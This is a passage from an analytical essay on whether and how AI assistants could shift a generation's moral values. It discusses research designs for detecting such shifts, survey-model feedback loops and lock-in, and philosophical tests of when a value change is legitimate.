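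The influence would also need to push users in the same direction. In Teng and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot pushed some people up the scale and others down. In a population split evenly between the low and high raters in their table, the average would rise only from 5.34 to 5.82, even if the chatbot caused all of the change. The gap between the groups would shrink much more, from 4.30 points to 2.30. If four fifths of the population were high raters, the average would fall slightly instead. A developer who tracked only the average could miss that people's views were becoming more alike.

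A few companies supply most of the assistants that people use, so if their models share a moral leaning, they could move millions of users in the same direction. But assistants that adapt to each user could have the opposite effect. In Tomašev and colleagues' model, for example, each assistant pulls its user toward that user's own past values.

Finally, the shift would have to last for decades. The longest follow-up in the persuasion experiments was ten months, and a single conversation is a poor guide to what years of daily use might do. Survey evidence on Nazi schooling shows differences half a century later. Pupils in those schools heard the same message from many people over several years, and so did their classmates. An assistant's influence might last longer if a teenager's friends used the same one and reinforced what it had taught her, or it might fade once she left home and met people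 who disagreed.

### Why an ordinary survey cannot isolate AI

People born later met AI earlier in life. By 2045, nearly every American under 25 will probably have used AI assistants since childhood, and nobody over 50 will have. If the two groups disagree about a moral question, the reason could be AI or anything else that changed between their childhoods, such as schooling, religion, family size or social media. This problem adds to the older one of separating the effects of age, period and cohort.

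Researchers testing for a cohort effect would need to know when people started using AI, not just how much they use it now. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) found that 54% of Americans aged 18 to 29 use chatbots to search for information, compared with 53% of those aged 30 to 49 and 20% of those aged 65 and over. A 25-year-old and a 45-year-old may use the same assistant equally often today but have first used AI at very different stages of life.

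A single survey can also miss a real effect. If AI lowers support for a view by 10 points in every age group, and the young would otherwise have been 5 points more supportive than the old, the survey will find the same 5-point gap it would have found without AI. Comparing the results with earlier surveys would show the 10-point fall, but not its cause.

### Comparing schools and countries

The studies of Chinese textbooks and Indian cable television avoided this problem because the influence reached some places before others. Researchers could study AI in the same way. Suppose one school district gives every pupil an AI assistant in 2027, and a similar district waits until 2030. Between the school leavers of 2026 and 2029, support for some moral view rises from 50% to 58% in the first district and from 46% to 50% in the second. If the two districts would otherwise have changed by the same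 amount, support in the first would have risen by 4 points anyway, and the assistant caused the other 4.

Pupils in the second district can still use AI at home. If 95% of pupils in the first district use an assistant and 75% in the second do, the policy changed whether 20% of pupils use one. A difference of 4 points across all pupils then implies an average shift of 4 ÷ 0.20, or 20 points, among the pupils whose use the policy changed. Dividing by 0.20 also multiplies errors by five, so if something unrelated to the policy raised the first district's average by 1 point more than the second's, the estimate would be off by 5 points.

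Countries might offer a sharper contrast, because companies launch services at different times and some governments block them. But countries differ in more ways than neighbouring school districts, so it is harder to argue that their views would have changed in the same way without AI. Age limits could provide another comparison if companies enforced them, but the number of 9-year-olds already using chatbots suggests they don't.

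### Comparing people who use AI differently

Within a single cohort, some people use AI for hours a day and others hardly at all. If heavy users have different moral views from light users of the same age, birth year can't explain the gap. But AI may not have caused it either, because people choose how much to use AI. The JED survey linked using chatbots when distressed to poorer mental health, but its researchers warned that pupils who were already struggling might be more likely to turn to AI.

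It would help to interview the same people repeatedly, as in Lee and Mutz's panel. Researchers could record children's views before they start using AI heavily, then check whether those views change afterwards. But something else in a child's life could change at the same time. A boy who falls out with his friends may talk more to a chatbot and become more cynical about loyalty, even if the chatbot has no effect on his views.

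Random assignment deals with this problem. Velez and his colleagues randomised how a chatbot behaved, and others could randomise who gets access to one. But a long trial of access would be difficult now, because participants who weren't given a chatbot would probably use one elsewhere. It may be more practical to give every participant an assistant and randomise which one they get.

A trial would also have to be large. A simple comparison needs about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1-percentage-point difference on a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly. Asking everyone the same question beforehand reduces that number, but keeping thousands of teenagers in a trial for several years would still be expensive. Ethics also limits what researchers can test. They may reasonably compare assistants that families already use, but few parents would let them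 secretly steer a child's moral views.

### Checking whether views follow the models

Researchers could also look for a pattern that other causes would be unlikely to produce. They would regularly ask the leading AI models the same moral questions, record the answers, and check whether each model's users moved toward its answers, especially where the models disagree. Suppose one model usually answers that lying to spare a friend's feelings is acceptable, and another that it is wrong. A general change in the culture should shift both groups of users in the same direction. If the groups instead move apart, each toward its own model's answer, AI is a more likely cause.

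People may choose a model because they already agree with it, and their views may have been diverging before they chose. Randomly assigning the models would solve this. Model updates could also help if a company changes, on a known date, how its assistant answers a question, while its competitors' assistants stay the same. If users of the updated model then change their views and other users don't, it would be hard to attribute the difference to people's choice of model.

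Models also differ in how persuasive they are. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. Two models with the same moral leaning could therefore move their users by different amounts, so researchers would need to measure persuasiveness as well as leaning.

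The greatest weakness of this approach is that it depends on the models disagreeing. If they all lean the same way, their users' views will shift in the same direction, and comparing them will show no effect. Yet a shared leaning could also shift a whole generation's views the furthest. To detect that shift, researchers would have to compare users with people who use little or no AI, and those people may be unusual in other ways.

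A girl who never uses a chatbot may still be influenced by AI, because her friends use it and she may read textbooks and news articles that people wrote with it. If she absorbs some of the same views as a user, comparing the two will understate how much AI has changed both their views. Surveys from before 2022 can show what earlier cohorts thought at her age, but not what her own cohort would have thought without AI. To estimate that, researchers would need to start interviewing children before they use AI much, and AI companies would need to keep a dated record of how each version of their models answered moral questions.

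## What happens when AI is aligned to views it helped to form?

A developer that keeps its collective target up to date will eventually survey people who grew up with its AI. If the AI has influenced their values, the developer will build that influence into its next model, which will then influence the next cohort. Each step in this feedback loop looks like good practice, because the developer is only asking the public what it wants.

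*The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) contrasts this loop with model collapse, in which models get worse because developers train them on earlier models' text. A developer can limit model collapse by keeping older data or filtering out machine-written text. But no filter will catch a survey answer from a woman who holds her view because of conversations with an assistant at fifteen. The usual remedies assume that developers can still find people whom AI has not influenced, and that may stop being true.

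### A worked example

This illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose pollsters measure views on a moral question from 0 to 100. Let *u* be the average view that a cohort would reach without AI, and *c* the average view of the cohort before it. The pull of the model, *k*, runs from 0 (no influence) to 1 (the cohort simply adopts the model's view). The developer copies the latest cohort's view into each new model but also adds a fixed bias, *b*, perhaps because its raters or its written principles lean one way. The model's view is then *c* + *b*, and the next cohort's view is:

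(1 − *k*)*u* + *k*(*c* + *b*)

Suppose *u* is 50, *b* is 5 and *k* is 0.8. The last cohort before AI is at 50, so the first model is at 55. The first cohort to grow up with it reaches 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 55, or 54. The developer surveys that cohort and builds the next model at 59. The next cohort then reaches 57.2. The steps shrink as the cohorts move further from 50, and views settle at *u* + *kb*/(1 − *k*), which is 70. If *k* is only 0.2, they settle at 51.25.

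The last column of the table shows what happens if the developer surveys all adults instead, giving equal weight to the four most recent cohorts:

| Cohort raised with AI | *k* = 0.2 | *k* = 0.8 | *k* = 0.8, four cohorts counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 51.0 | 54.0 | 54.0 |
| Second | 51.2 | 57.2 | 54.8 |
| Third | 51.2 | 59.8 | 55.8 |
| Fifth | 51.2 | 63.4 | 58.3 |
| Tenth | 51.2 | 67.9 | 62.3 |
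| Eventually | 51.25 | 70 | 70 |

Counting older cohorts slows the shift a good deal but doesn't change where it ends. At first, three of the four cohorts grew up before AI, and their views keep the model near 50. Once those people have died, everyone the developer surveys grew up with AI. This example assumes that older adults' views are settled. If AI changed their views too, the delay would be shorter.

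The eventual shift is larger than the bias whenever *k* is above one half. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) proves a similar result for people who influence one another through a social network and communicate through AI. Under certain conditions, the AI moves the average opinion further than its one-off bias alone would.

If the developer makes a mistake only once, its effect fades. Say the first model is at 70 by accident, and the developer copies every later cohort exactly. With *k* at 0.8, the cohorts reach 66, then 62.8, then 60.2, and drift back to 50. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) proves that a wide range of systems recover in this way. A developer that keeps retraining a model on data the model has influenced can still recover the "stable signal", the part of the data that doesn't depend on the model, even when that part is weak.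 If a video's ranking on a website accounts for 90% of people's clicks and its quality for 10%, repeated retraining, with suitable adjustments, will eventually rank videos by quality.

This is reassuring about accidents but not about a bias that recurs in every model. Retraining preserves a constant bias because it is mathematically indistinguishable from a stable signal. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) describes a related proof from 2007 that a chain of idealised learners, each taught by the one before, converges on the assumptions they all started with, whatever the first learner was taught.

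### Why the surveys seem to confirm the model

Suppose the developer checks each model against the next survey of young people. If the first model had no influence, it would be at 55 and the young at 50, and the developer might notice the five-point error. With *k* at 0.8, the young are at 54, so the error looks like only one point because the young have moved toward the model.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, distinguish between a model that predicts people well by learning what they are like and one that does so by steering them toward its predictions. They call a model stable if it still fits the data best after its use has changed that data, and they compare this to an echo chamber. The developer of a stable model has no reason in the data to change it, but also can't tell from the data how people would have turned out with a different model.

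In the example, surveys find successive cohorts at 50, 54, 57.2 and 59.8. At least three explanations fit these figures exactly:

- The young would have stayed at 50, and a biased AI is carrying them away from it.
- The young would have jumped to 70 at once, and an unbiased AI is holding them back, because each model copies the cohort before (0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 50 is also 54).
- AI has no effect, and the young are changing for other reasons.

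A record of how each model answered the question would show in which direction the AI changed young people's views, if it changed them at all. If *m* is the model's view and *y* is the view of the young people who grew up with it, rearranging the formula gives the view they would have held without it, *u* = *y* + (*y* − *m*) × *k*/(1 − *k*). For example, young people at 54 would have been below 54 without the model if it was at 55, and above 54 if it was at 50.

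It doesn't show how far, because that depends on *k*. The developer has to multiply the gap between the young and the model by 4 if *k* is 0.8, and by a quarter if *k* is 0.2. When the multiplier is 4, a three-point polling error becomes a twelve-point error. Hardt shows how to work out the strength of the feedback from a few successive retrainings, but the method works only if nothing else is changing. Where generations differ for other reasons too, the developer would need experiments to estimate *k*. The calculation also assumes that the model gives everyone the same answer, which an assistant that adapts to each user does not.

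### Mistaking an echo for evidence

People in the worked example are influenced by AI but don't become more certain of their views. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) studies how a feedback loop could make a group both wrong and confident. Lock-in is when a set of beliefs or values becomes dominant and very hard to change.

Their mathematical model has one AI and *N* − 1 people who are trying to estimate an unknown number. In each round, people make their own imperfect measurements and tell the AI what they now believe. The AI combines their beliefs and reports the result back, but people don't talk to one another. The AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁ (lambda), and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value, and a weight of 0.1 means treating it as a tenth of what was stated.

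People mistakenly treat the AI as an independent source. Suppose a man thinks an unknown number is 7 and tells the AI, whose answer then moves slightly toward 7. He takes this as fresh support, becomes more confident, and reports his new confidence to the AI. Like everyone else using the AI, he has counted his own evidence twice.

Each trip from the people to the AI and back multiplies the weight of old evidence by (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this product is 1 or less, everyone's belief converges on the truth. If it is above 1, the weight of old evidence grows exponentially, while people's own measurements accumulate only at a steady rate. Early errors then outweigh all later evidence, and Qiu and colleagues prove that the group is certain to settle on a false answer. In their simulations with the product at 1.1, all 15 runs did so.

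With 100 people and one AI, weights just above 0.1 are enough to pass the threshold, since 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 is 1. If the weights stayed the same for an AI with a billion users, lock-in would seem almost inevitable, but Qiu and colleagues note that trust tends to fall as groups grow. Suppose the AI averages its users' beliefs, so that λ₁ is 1/(*N* − 1). The product is then λ₂, however many users there are, so lock-in requires λ₂ to exceed 1, which means that people give the AI's belief more weight than its stated confidence warrants. Some people may do this, but it is a much stronger assumption than a weight of 0.1.

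Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They used a small language model to play 100 people and an authority those people consulted. The people's starting opinions were drawn from a Reddit debating forum. The authority's opinions came only from the group, but the simulated people believed it was an expert. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. One topic was whether people would remember the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg as a failure to her own ideals because she did not retire. Opinions started in two opposing clusters, with an average near 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and ended around 0.9.

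The simulation shows that the loop can produce agreement, but it is weak evidence about real people. The simulated people received no new outside information that might have changed their minds. Language models are also poor stand-ins for people with varied values. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) gave about 1,200 simulated people value profiles taken from real survey respondents, and more than half failed to express those values from the start. Some of the convergence in Qiu and colleagues' simulation could therefore come from the tendencies of the language model that played every part.

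### Evidence from real conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for the loop outside simulations using WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. They extracted the concepts users raised, kept the 2.5% most closely related to morality, politics or religion, and measured how varied these were. A fall in variety could be an early sign of lock-in.

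Qiu and colleagues found that variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. They also looked at three dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model. On their main measure, the trend turned downward each time, though another measure showed a possible upward turn on one of those dates. Among the heaviest 1% of users, all six estimates linked new versions to less variety, but only two were statistically significant.

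The sudden turns are the most interesting finding because slow changes in who used the site, or why, can't easily explain them. But people may have used a new version for different tasks, and Qiu and colleagues say they don't yet know why variety fell. A narrower range of subjects also doesn't show that values changed, since users could raise fewer moral subjects and disagree about them as much as before. And a drop after an update doesn't show that the new version had learned from people influenced by earlier versions, which is the part of the loop that matters most here.

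### A personal assistant that lags behind

In the loops described so far, everyone shares one AI. Tomašev and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, give each person an assistant that learns that person's values and also influences them. The core of their model is two equations:

Rate of change of *V* = α(*M* − *V*) + *w*(*E* − *V*)

Rate of change of *M* = λ(*V* − *M*)

*V* stands for the user's values, *M* for the assistant's model of those values, and *E* for the values best suited to current conditions. The user learns from experience at rate *w*, which pulls *V* toward *E*. The assistant pulls *V* toward *M* with strength α and updates *M* at rate λ, which does not refer to trust here. Because *M* is built from the user's past, the assistant pulls the user toward values they used to hold.

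If conditions change at a constant speed *v*, the user eventually follows at the same speed but some distance behind. This lag is (α + λ)/(λ*w*) times *v*. The default settings in the simulations are α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and *w* = 0.05, and the lag follows in three steps:

1. The assistant closes a tenth of the gap between itself and the user at each step. To keep up with a user moving at speed *v*, it has to be 10*v* behind.
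2. It pulls the user back by a tenth of that gap, which is *v*.
3. The user has to move forward at *v* and also overcome a backward pull of *v*. Experience must therefore supply a push of 2*v*, which takes a lag of 2*v* ÷ 0.05, or 40*v*.

The assistant doubles the lag, which would be 20*v* without it. The lag depends heavily on how fast the assistant updates. It is 22*v* if λ is 1 and 220*v* if λ is 0.01.

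The gap between user and assistant is *v*/λ, which doesn't depend on α, so an assistant with a strong influence seems to match its user as well as one with a weak influence. Tomašev and colleagues assume that people use an assistant more when it matches them well, so a user may keep relying on it while both fall behind, which they call a trust trap. As in the survey example, a good match is weak evidence of where the person would have been without AI.

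After sudden, extreme changes in conditions, the model's simulated users with weakly influential assistants (α = 0.1) adapted quickly, while those with strongly influential ones (α = 0.5) seemed stuck with outdated values. But the equations imply that even the second group would catch up eventually if conditions then stayed the same. With the default values of λ and *w*, the remaining gap would end up halving about every 32 steps for the first group and every 89 for the second, compared with 14 for people without AI. This is a long delay, whereas lock-in in Qiu and colleagues' model is permanent.

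The delay gets worse if people's values shape the conditions they have to adapt to, for example through the laws they vote for. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation", because institutions change slowly when people do. If institutions adjust to public opinion as fast as people learn from experience, the speed of change under their formula is half what outside forces alone would produce. With AI at the default settings, it drops to a third.

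In an extension of the model, the developer also pulls every assistant toward a fixed set of values, such as a written constitution. Assistants then draw their users toward those values, and this pull continues even when nothing else is changing. At the default settings, if an assistant gives the developer's values the same weight as the user's, the user ends up halfway between the developer's values and the ones that suit current conditions.

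### A right answer and a fixed population

Both models assume there is something correct for people to track. In Qiu and colleagues' model it is the unknown number, and in Tomašev and colleagues' it is *E*. Without that assumption, the equations can still describe a group becoming certain or a person changing slowly, but they can't show that either is bad.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that *E* could move in a harmful direction, such as toward weaker human rights, and that attachment to older values would then be protective. An assistant that slowed the spread of Nazi ideas among German children in the 1930s would have helped them, although the slowdown would count as a loss in the model.

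Neither model includes births or deaths. Tomašev and colleagues say theirs is therefore reasonable only for changes within a generation. Generational replacement could weaken both kinds of lock-in, because a child has no past values for a personal assistant to preserve and has not spent years becoming more confident in a false belief.

However, the assistant needs default values before it can adapt to the child. If the developer collected those values from adults, the assistant will present each new cohort with its elders' views at the age when people may be most open to influence. If the defaults are the developer's own principles, it will present those instead. So the effect of generational replacement depends on an assistant's default answers at least as much as on how well it adapts later.

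### Holding a generation back or carrying it along

AI could keep a generation's values close to its elders' or lead it to adopt new ones. In the first case, a developer would survey young people, find that they largely agree with their parents, and see no reason to change the values its AI is aligned to. In the second, the developer would find wide support for a new view and treat that view as the public's will.

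The same AI could speed up a change in views or slow it down, depending on how fast views would have moved without it. Suppose, in the worked example, that each cohort's view would be *v* points higher than the last one's without AI. If the developer copies only the latest cohort, views eventually end up *k*(*b* − *v*)/(1 − *k*) points from where they would have been. Let *k* be 0.8 and *b* be 5 again. AI then puts views 12 points ahead if cohorts would have moved by 2 points each, but 20 points behind if they would have moved by 10, even though it leans toward the new view.

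Counting older cohorts helps keep AI from carrying young people's views too far, but it can hold those views back instead. If each cohort would have moved by 4 points, a developer that copies only the latest cohort eventually carries the young 4 points too far, while one that gives equal weight to four cohorts leaves them 20 points behind.

There is some evidence that current models' views of public values are both out of date and skewed. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) asked four models to estimate how people in 40 countries would answer ten questions from the World Values Survey. When the prompt named no year, the models' estimates for countries whose values had measurably changed were on average 4.5 to 7 years behind the latest survey. When asked about particular years, the models also understated change. For the ten countries that had moved steadily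 in one direction, the typical estimate captured between 45% and 68% of the movement, depending on the model.

Yet three of the four models placed countries further toward "self-expression", which includes tolerance and equality between the sexes, than the latest surveys did. Most of the countries had been moving in that direction, so the models were ahead of the surveys on these subjects. Three of the four also placed countries slightly too far toward traditional views on religion, authority and family. Claude and GPT made both errors. The biases were small compared with the differences between countries, and the study tested the models' estimates about populations, not their moral advice to users. But it suggests that a single model could slow changes in people's values on some subjects and speed them up on others.

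Developers may also share a bias. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) found that using any of three commercial models temporarily shifted people's priorities toward a more personal focus. Comparing one company's users with another's would not reveal a shared bias.

*The Generation Gap* (Liu, Maturi et al., 2024) found that the values of the language models it tested were generally closer to those of younger people, though this varied by subject. If assistants with this bias influence people of all ages, they will draw older people toward the views of the young. Older people's agreement is normally a useful sign that the young have good reasons for their views, but in this case it could result from the assistants' influence.

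## When could a shift caused by AI count as progress?

Suppose that in 2045 most people under thirty believe it is wrong to eat animals, and researchers establish that AI assistants caused much of the change. An older critic might conclude that nobody needs to take this belief seriously, since young people hold it only because AI taught it to them.

The usual reply is that the critic commits the genetic fallacy, judging a belief by where it came from instead of by the reasons for and against it. Jong and Visala, in *Evolutionary debunking arguments against theism, reconsidered*, describe the fallacy as confusing how people came to hold a belief with what justifies it. For example, if a habitual liar tells a boy that Paris is in France, the boy still learns something true.

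If an outside cause were enough to discredit a value, it would discredit every generation's values, since earlier generations also got theirs from outside sources, including schools, churches and television. The critic's own view of meat probably owes a lot to what they ate as a child. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, point out that many institutions deliberately shape what people want, as when schools teach tolerance or health campaigns try to discourage smoking.

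### When a belief's cause matters

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose to study at Oxford rather than Harvard. He later noticed that Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation tended to accept the distinction between analytic and synthetic statements (roughly, those true by definition and those whose truth depends on how the world is). Those trained at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen found this disturbing, because having gone to Oxford is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

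Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, uses Cohen's story to set out a puzzle about irrelevant influences, which affect a person's belief but have no bearing on whether it is true. Some of these influences are clearly a problem, but if every one made a belief irrational, people would have to give up nearly everything they think.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that someone in Cohen's position could simply check whether his reasons were good and, if they were, consider himself lucky to have gone to Oxford. Vavova replies that a person who learns that a hypnotist made her believe that Portland is the capital of Maine should doubt her belief, like the woman in Dale and Saad's baobab pill example. Vavova thinks that learning about an influence matters when it is evidence of a mistake.

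A stronger version of the critic's complaint applies the reasoning of the drift objection to AI. If AI would have led the young to their view whether or not the view was right, their holding it is no evidence for it. Philosophers call this a debunking argument. Such arguments use a belief's origin to undermine its justification, as Kahane explains in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*. They don't show that the belief is false.

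Suppose an observer thinks there is a 40% chance that eating animals is wrong, and AI then leads most young people to that view. If AI had a 90% chance of doing this whether or not the view was right, their agreement is no evidence either way, and the observer's estimate should stay at 40%. If AI had a 90% chance of spreading the view if it was right and a 60% chance if it was wrong, the estimate should rise to 50%.

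The argument therefore removes a reason to defer to the young but gives no reason to think they are wrong. The critic can disregard how many young people reject meat, but still has to answer what they say about animal suffering. The same argument applies to the critic's own generation. If people who grew up eating meat would have approved of it whether or not it was right, the number who approve isn't evidence that it is right.

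However, a careless debunker could end up using this argument to reject all moral beliefs. It is hard to say what people would have believed if cruelty were morally acceptable, because nobody can easily imagine a world just like this one in which it is. Moral truths also don't seem to cause beliefs in the way that facts about Maine cause entries in an atlas. The debunker could perhaps end up rejecting the principle behind debunking too, since no observable fact causes people to believe that principle either.

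Researchers can avoid some of this difficulty by asking only whether users would have followed the assistant just as readily if its developer had built it to lean the other way. If they would have, the assistant's influence had little to do with the merits of its view. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to assistants that argue opposite sides. Teng and colleagues have already found that a chatbot can push moral ratings in either direction.

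Kahane points out that debunking arguments also assume a moral truth that people can miss. Someone who follows Kitcher would instead ask how closely the process of change resembled a fair and informed conversation. On either view, it matters how the young changed their minds.

### Self-determination

Nora Ammann's *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* argues that AI systems should neither change people's values illegitimately nor prevent legitimate changes. A change is legitimate if the process respects the person whose values change, whatever the new values are. A developer therefore can't solve the problem by trying to keep everyone's values fixed, since that would prevent legitimate changes too.

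Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel finds it dull but suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening to it and going to concerts. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley has no opinion until a recommendation system repeatedly recommends videos about the joys of jazz.

Daniel, Elsa and Finley all end up with the same taste, so any difference in legitimacy must lie in how they got it. Ammann judges legitimacy by self-determination, meaning how far the person directs the change and can slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have stopped at any time, but the cult made stopping very hard for Elsa. Finley's case is mixed. Nobody forced Finley to watch, but the system chose the videos, and the company behind it had commercial motives.

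Children are a hard case for this test. A four-year-old whose parents teach her to share did not ask to become less selfish and could not have stopped the lessons, but few people would object to the teaching. Ammann names parenting and education as areas where her account needs more work. Both areas matter a great deal for AI, because a child who starts using it at eight has few settled values to guide how she changes.

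### Response to reasons

A change in someone's values responds to reasons if a relevant consideration caused it and the person would reconsider on learning that the consideration was false. Suppose a man gives up pork after reading a report on how a farm treats its pigs. His change responds to reasons if he would think again on discovering that the report was invented.

The test is harder to apply to a woman who stops condemning homosexuality after her brother comes out. She may have heard no argument and be unable to give one, yet she has learned how the old rule affects someone. If only arguments count as reasons, the test excludes the influence that mattered most in Lee and Mutz's panel. But if any moving experience counts, a change caused by a skilful propaganda film might pass too.

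An assistant could also satisfy the test while misleading people. It might offer only true and relevant facts but leave out facts that support the other side. Users would be responding to real reasons but would still believe something that the full set of reasons doesn't support.

### Endorsement on reflection

Perhaps the people who changed should judge whether the shift was progress. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, discusses such a test from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who wrote about "nudges", small changes in how a choice is presented. An influence passes their "as judged by themselves" test if the person is happy with both the decision and the way it came about.

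In Pettigrew's counterexample, a person firmly wants not to adopt a child, and values time with friends and voluntary work instead. The government uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail until the person agrees to adopt. The new parent then loves the child so much that they are glad the government used these methods when it reveals them. The influence passes the test, though the government hardly respected the person's autonomy.

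The philosopher L. A. Paul calls events like becoming a parent transformative experiences, because they teach people something they could not have known beforehand and change what they care about most. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* includes changes of ideology as possible cases, and notes that people can lose the ability to take up their old outlook. A convert may therefore be a poor judge of whether her old values were worse.

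Paul and Sunstein (2025) conclude in *As Judged by Themselves* that the test gives no unique answer for such changes, because people might be happy either way. One assistant could make a teenager more independent, and another could make her more devoted to her family. She might sincerely endorse either result, so her endorsement would not show which assistant had treated her better.

Asking which values she would *like* to have doesn't solve the problem because, as Pettigrew observes, people's preferences about their own preferences often change at the same time as the preferences themselves. It also matters when people have to endorse their values. An addict may pass the test if people only have to endorse their values while they hold them, but many contented parents would fail if their earlier selves had to endorse the later values.

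For a person's own decisions, Pettigrew favours a weighted average of how their past, present and future selves value each outcome. Suppose a man rates his life without a child at 6 out of 10 and expects to keep that rating if he stays childless. He now rates life as a parent at 4, but would rate it at 9 after adopting. If his present and future selves count equally, adopting scores 6.5, which is higher than the 6 for staying childless. If his present self gets 70% of the weight, adopting scores 5.5, which is lower.

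The answer depends on the weights, which Pettigrew acknowledges are an open question. He did not design the average as a test of outside influence, and using it as one would also be troubling, because the more thoroughly an assistant made people love their new values, the higher the change would score.

### Reversal and rival views

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that when AI can alter what people prefer, the fact that they use or buy something is no longer independent evidence that it is good for them. It concludes that more powerful influence calls for stronger safeguards, including disclosure and the ability to contest and reverse the influence.

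Being able to reverse a change in values protects against mistakes, but a change can be hard to reverse because it was well founded. Someone who has understood why slavery is wrong will not easily go back to approving of it. The better test is whether she would still listen to a serious objection. A cult member who can leave at any time but has learned to ignore every critic does badly on this test.

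A later version of *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes caps on an AI system's total influence on a person's preferences over a period and on the largest single shift it causes. It measures both against how those preferences would have developed under some reference system. The caps would limit the damage from a bad influence, but they can't be used to tell whether an influence is bad. One good argument could exceed the cap on single shifts in an evening, while a flattering assistant might stay under it for years by changing someone's preferences slowly.

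Hearing rival views seems a more direct safeguard, because people who know the best case against their view have had a chance to notice what is wrong with it. But in Cohen's story, the philosophers at both universities knew the same arguments and still tended to adopt the local opinion. An assistant could likewise describe both sides fairly and still influence users by seeming to favour one.

Exposure to opposing arguments isn't always necessary either. Parents can tell a child that slavery is wrong without first presenting the best case for it. The test is most useful where informed people still disagree, but an AI could influence people's judgement of which questions those are.

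### A party that profits

The philosopher Bernard Williams proposed that people's acceptance of a justification for power doesn't count if that power produced the acceptance. Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, says this "Critical Theory Principle" is meant to exclude circular justifications. A state that uses its schools and media to brainwash citizens cannot cite their approval as proof of its legitimacy. Newey writes in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop* that Williams would ask whether people would still accept their rulers if the people were not subject to force.

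Williams was concerned with coercive power, but the same circularity can arise with AI assistants, even though people can usually stop using them. If a company's assistants teach teenagers that AI companies deserve more trust, the company can't use the teenagers' trust as independent evidence that it deserves to be trusted.

Aytac describes a hard case in which citizens accept their state's justification for its power over other people because they identify with that power. Their acceptance fails the principle's test because the state's power helped to produce it, even though the state hasn't coerced or brainwashed them. Aytac concludes that the principle identifies faults in reasoning, which are not always cases of domination.

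Someone can also profit from a true belief, as a vaccine manufacturer does when people learn that its vaccine works. So a profit motive is a good reason to look for independent evidence, but not to reject the view. Williams directed his objection at claims that people accept *solely* because of somebody's power, so having another good reason to accept the claim would answer it.

### One generation's power over the next

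The tests so far apply to one person at a time. In lectures in 1943, the writer C. S. Lewis asked what would happen if a whole generation could choose the values of its descendants. He argued that humanity's power over nature is always the power of some people over others, including the power of the living over later generations. He thought a generation that could shape its descendants as it pleased would leave them weaker, however good the machines it gave them.

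Lewis contrasted two kinds of education. A Roman father who told his son that it was noble to die for his country believed it himself, and was passing on a value that bound them both, as an old bird teaches a young one to fly. Lewis feared that future educators, whom he called "conditioners", would not be bound by any values themselves and would instil whichever ones suited their purposes, treating the young more as a poultry-keeper treats chicks.

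Another test his contrast suggests is whether those who shape people's values accept the same values for themselves. A developer whose staff care about honesty and want their assistant to encourage it is closer to the father. A developer that chooses an assistant's moral outlook because it keeps customers subscribed is closer to the poultry-keeper.

But people can sincerely pass on terrible values, as many Nazi teachers surely did. Lewis would answer that legitimate reformers work within a moral tradition shared by all cultures, and show that a rule conflicts with something its defenders consider more fundamental. This answer helps only if such a tradition exists and people can agree on what it requires.

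He also assumes that somebody is in control, but an assistant may have a moral leaning that nobody at the company chose. The feedback loop between surveys and models can also give each cohort power over the next without anyone planning it.

### Telling moral change from noise

Most of these tests require knowing why people changed, but developers mainly see which answers people choose. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, show how little people's choices reveal about their reasons. They asked people to decide which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They described each patient by eight features, including the number of dependent children, the years of life to be gained and past violent crimes.

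Each session contained 60 comparisons, six of which appeared twice in every session. The main results come from 404 people who completed three to five sessions within about two weeks. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated comparison 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They changed their answers more often when the choice was hard or when they weighed more features, so the changes were not purely random.

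Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple model of each person's choices in each session. Among the 196 people in the groups with the steadiest answers, choices depended on fewer features over time. This pattern fits two explanations. People may have grown tired and started to ignore information, in which case an AI system should probably follow their earlier choices. Or practice may have helped them work out what they thought mattered, in which case it should follow their later ones.

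Keswani and colleagues therefore recommend asking people for their reasons as well as their choices. This would help, though a young person who got a view from an assistant may have got the reasons from it too. Researchers could test whether the view depends on those reasons. For example, if a student opposes a policy because she thinks it harms poor families, they could show her good evidence that it doesn't and see whether she reconsiders.

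In the study, members of the public made hypothetical decisions over a short period, so the results don't show how often moral views change in ordinary life. If views changed over several years of AI use, there would be even more possible explanations, and probably fewer records to help decide between them.

### Four cases

The tests can give different verdicts on the same change. Consider four hypothetical cases:

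- A man asks an assistant for the best argument against factory farming. He already thinks it is wrong to make dogs suffer for cheap food, and the assistant points out that pigs suffer in much the same way. He had never considered this, and can't find a relevant difference.
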